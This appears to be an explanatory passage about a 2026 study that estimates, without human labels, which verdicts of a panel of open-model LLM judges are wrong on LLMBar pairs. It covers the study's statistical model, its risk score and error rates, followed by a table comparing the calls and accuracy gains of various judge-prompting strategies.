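A strategy that raises accuracy by two points still leaves a user unsure which verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to estimate whether each verdict was wrong without human labels.

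The study tested five open models, whose names indicate sizes of 7 to 70 billion parameters, on all 419 LLMBar pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and with three wordings of the criterion. The standard wording asks for the better or correct answer. The strict one says that an answer with any material error should lose. The third tells the judge to check facts and whether the answers follow the instruction before choosing. With five judges and six conditions, each pair received 30 verdicts. The judges wrote no reasoning, and the team recorded the probability each one gave to its choice.

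With the original order and standard wording, the majority verdict of the five weaker judges was wrong on 37.1% of the held-out pairs. GPT-4 alone, with LLMBar's bare prompt, was wrong in about 23.5% of its verdicts on the same benchmark.

To find the risky verdicts, Ba and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the probabilities, expressed as log-odds that a judge prefers answer A:

log-odds = (judge's responsiveness × strength of the panel's preference on this pair) + judge's general leaning + shared effect of the condition + judge's own reaction to the condition + noise

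The model gives three warning signs for each pair.

- Ambiguity is high when the panel's estimated preference is close to even.
- Mismatch is high when a judge's probability differs from what the other four judges' answers would predict, or when the judge is itself unsure.
- Sensitivity is high when a change of order or wording should shift the probabilities a lot.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other unlabeled pairs, and the three combine into a risk score:

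risk = 1 − ∛((1 − ambiguity) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − sensitivity))

On one LLMBar pair, three of the five judges chose the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, so the risk was 1 − ∛(0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246) = 0.79. This was high enough to send the pair to a person.

Accepting only the half of the LLMBar pairs with the lowest risk cut the error rate from 37.1% to 23.8%. The panel was therefore wrong on about half of the remaining pairs, no better than guessing. Sorting by how evenly the judges split their votes helped less, leaving a 31.1% error rate in the safer half. The judges' average confidence did not help, because wrong verdicts were no more likely than right ones to come with low confidence.

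The method is weak at detecting confident wrong verdicts, the errors that matter most for following criteria. Among LLMBar pairs on which the panel's average probability favored one answer by at least 80%, a wrong verdict received a higher risk score than a right one only 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If all five judges confidently prefer the four-step password answer, the risk score may well be too low to flag the mistake. The method's overall lead on LLMBar is also small. It ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 65.4% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a 1979 method that estimates each judge's error rates, and the result varied by about four points between random splits of the data.

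To compute the sensitivity sign, the model estimates the typical effect of each condition for the panel and for each judge, then applies it to the pair's estimated preference. The sign therefore doesn't record whether the verdict on that pair flipped. Ba and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed with order or wording, though their design would have allowed it. They also don't report how well sensitivity predicts errors by itself. One of their cases, from the Chatbot Arena collection of human preferences, shows why sensitivity could be useful. All the judges agreed on the wrong answer, ambiguity and mismatch were ordinary, and only the sensitivity to answer order was extreme.

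### Calls and typical gains

The table lists how many calls each strategy needs to compare one pair in one order, or to score or check one answer, and its typical gain in points. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for GPT-4 and the second is the average of the 25 open models. In the last column, a single unlabeled figure is the average of the 25 models over the natural pairs, MT-Bench and InstruSum.

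The reported gain for GPT-4 from PRePair is probably too high because Jeong and colleagues measured it from a lower baseline. Much of the gain from averaging eight scores may come from breaking ties.

| Strategy | Calls | Baseline | Adversarial pairs | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1 | Bare prompt | +7.7 (GPT-4) | +2.0 (GPT-4, natural pairs) |
| One-sentence criterion | 1 | Generic prompt | – | +3.0 (GPT-5.4, RewardBench 2) |
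| Self-generated metrics | 2 | Rules | +1.2 / +2.7 | +0.3 |
| Self-generated reference | 2 | Rules | +1.8 / +4.0 | −0.2 |
| Metrics and reference | 3 | Rules | +2.0 / +4.8 | +0.3 |
| PRePair | 3 | Rules | +3.1 / +8.3 | −0.5 |
| Chain of thought | 1, longer | Rules | −4.2 / +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Swap and synthesize | 2 or 3 | Rules | −0.7 / +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Nine votes with chain of thought | 9 | Rules | +0.6 (25 models) | −0.2 |
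| Five votes on one requirement | 5 | One vote | – | −0.1 to +4.3 (six judges, coding records) |
| Eight averaged scores | 1, with 8 replies | One score | – | +9.8 (GPT-5.4, RewardBench 2) |
| Extended reasoning switched on | 1, longer | Reasoning off | – | +10.5 (Qwen 3 4B, RewardBench) |
| High instead of default effort | 1, longer | Default effort | – | No clear change (three judges, nine panels) |
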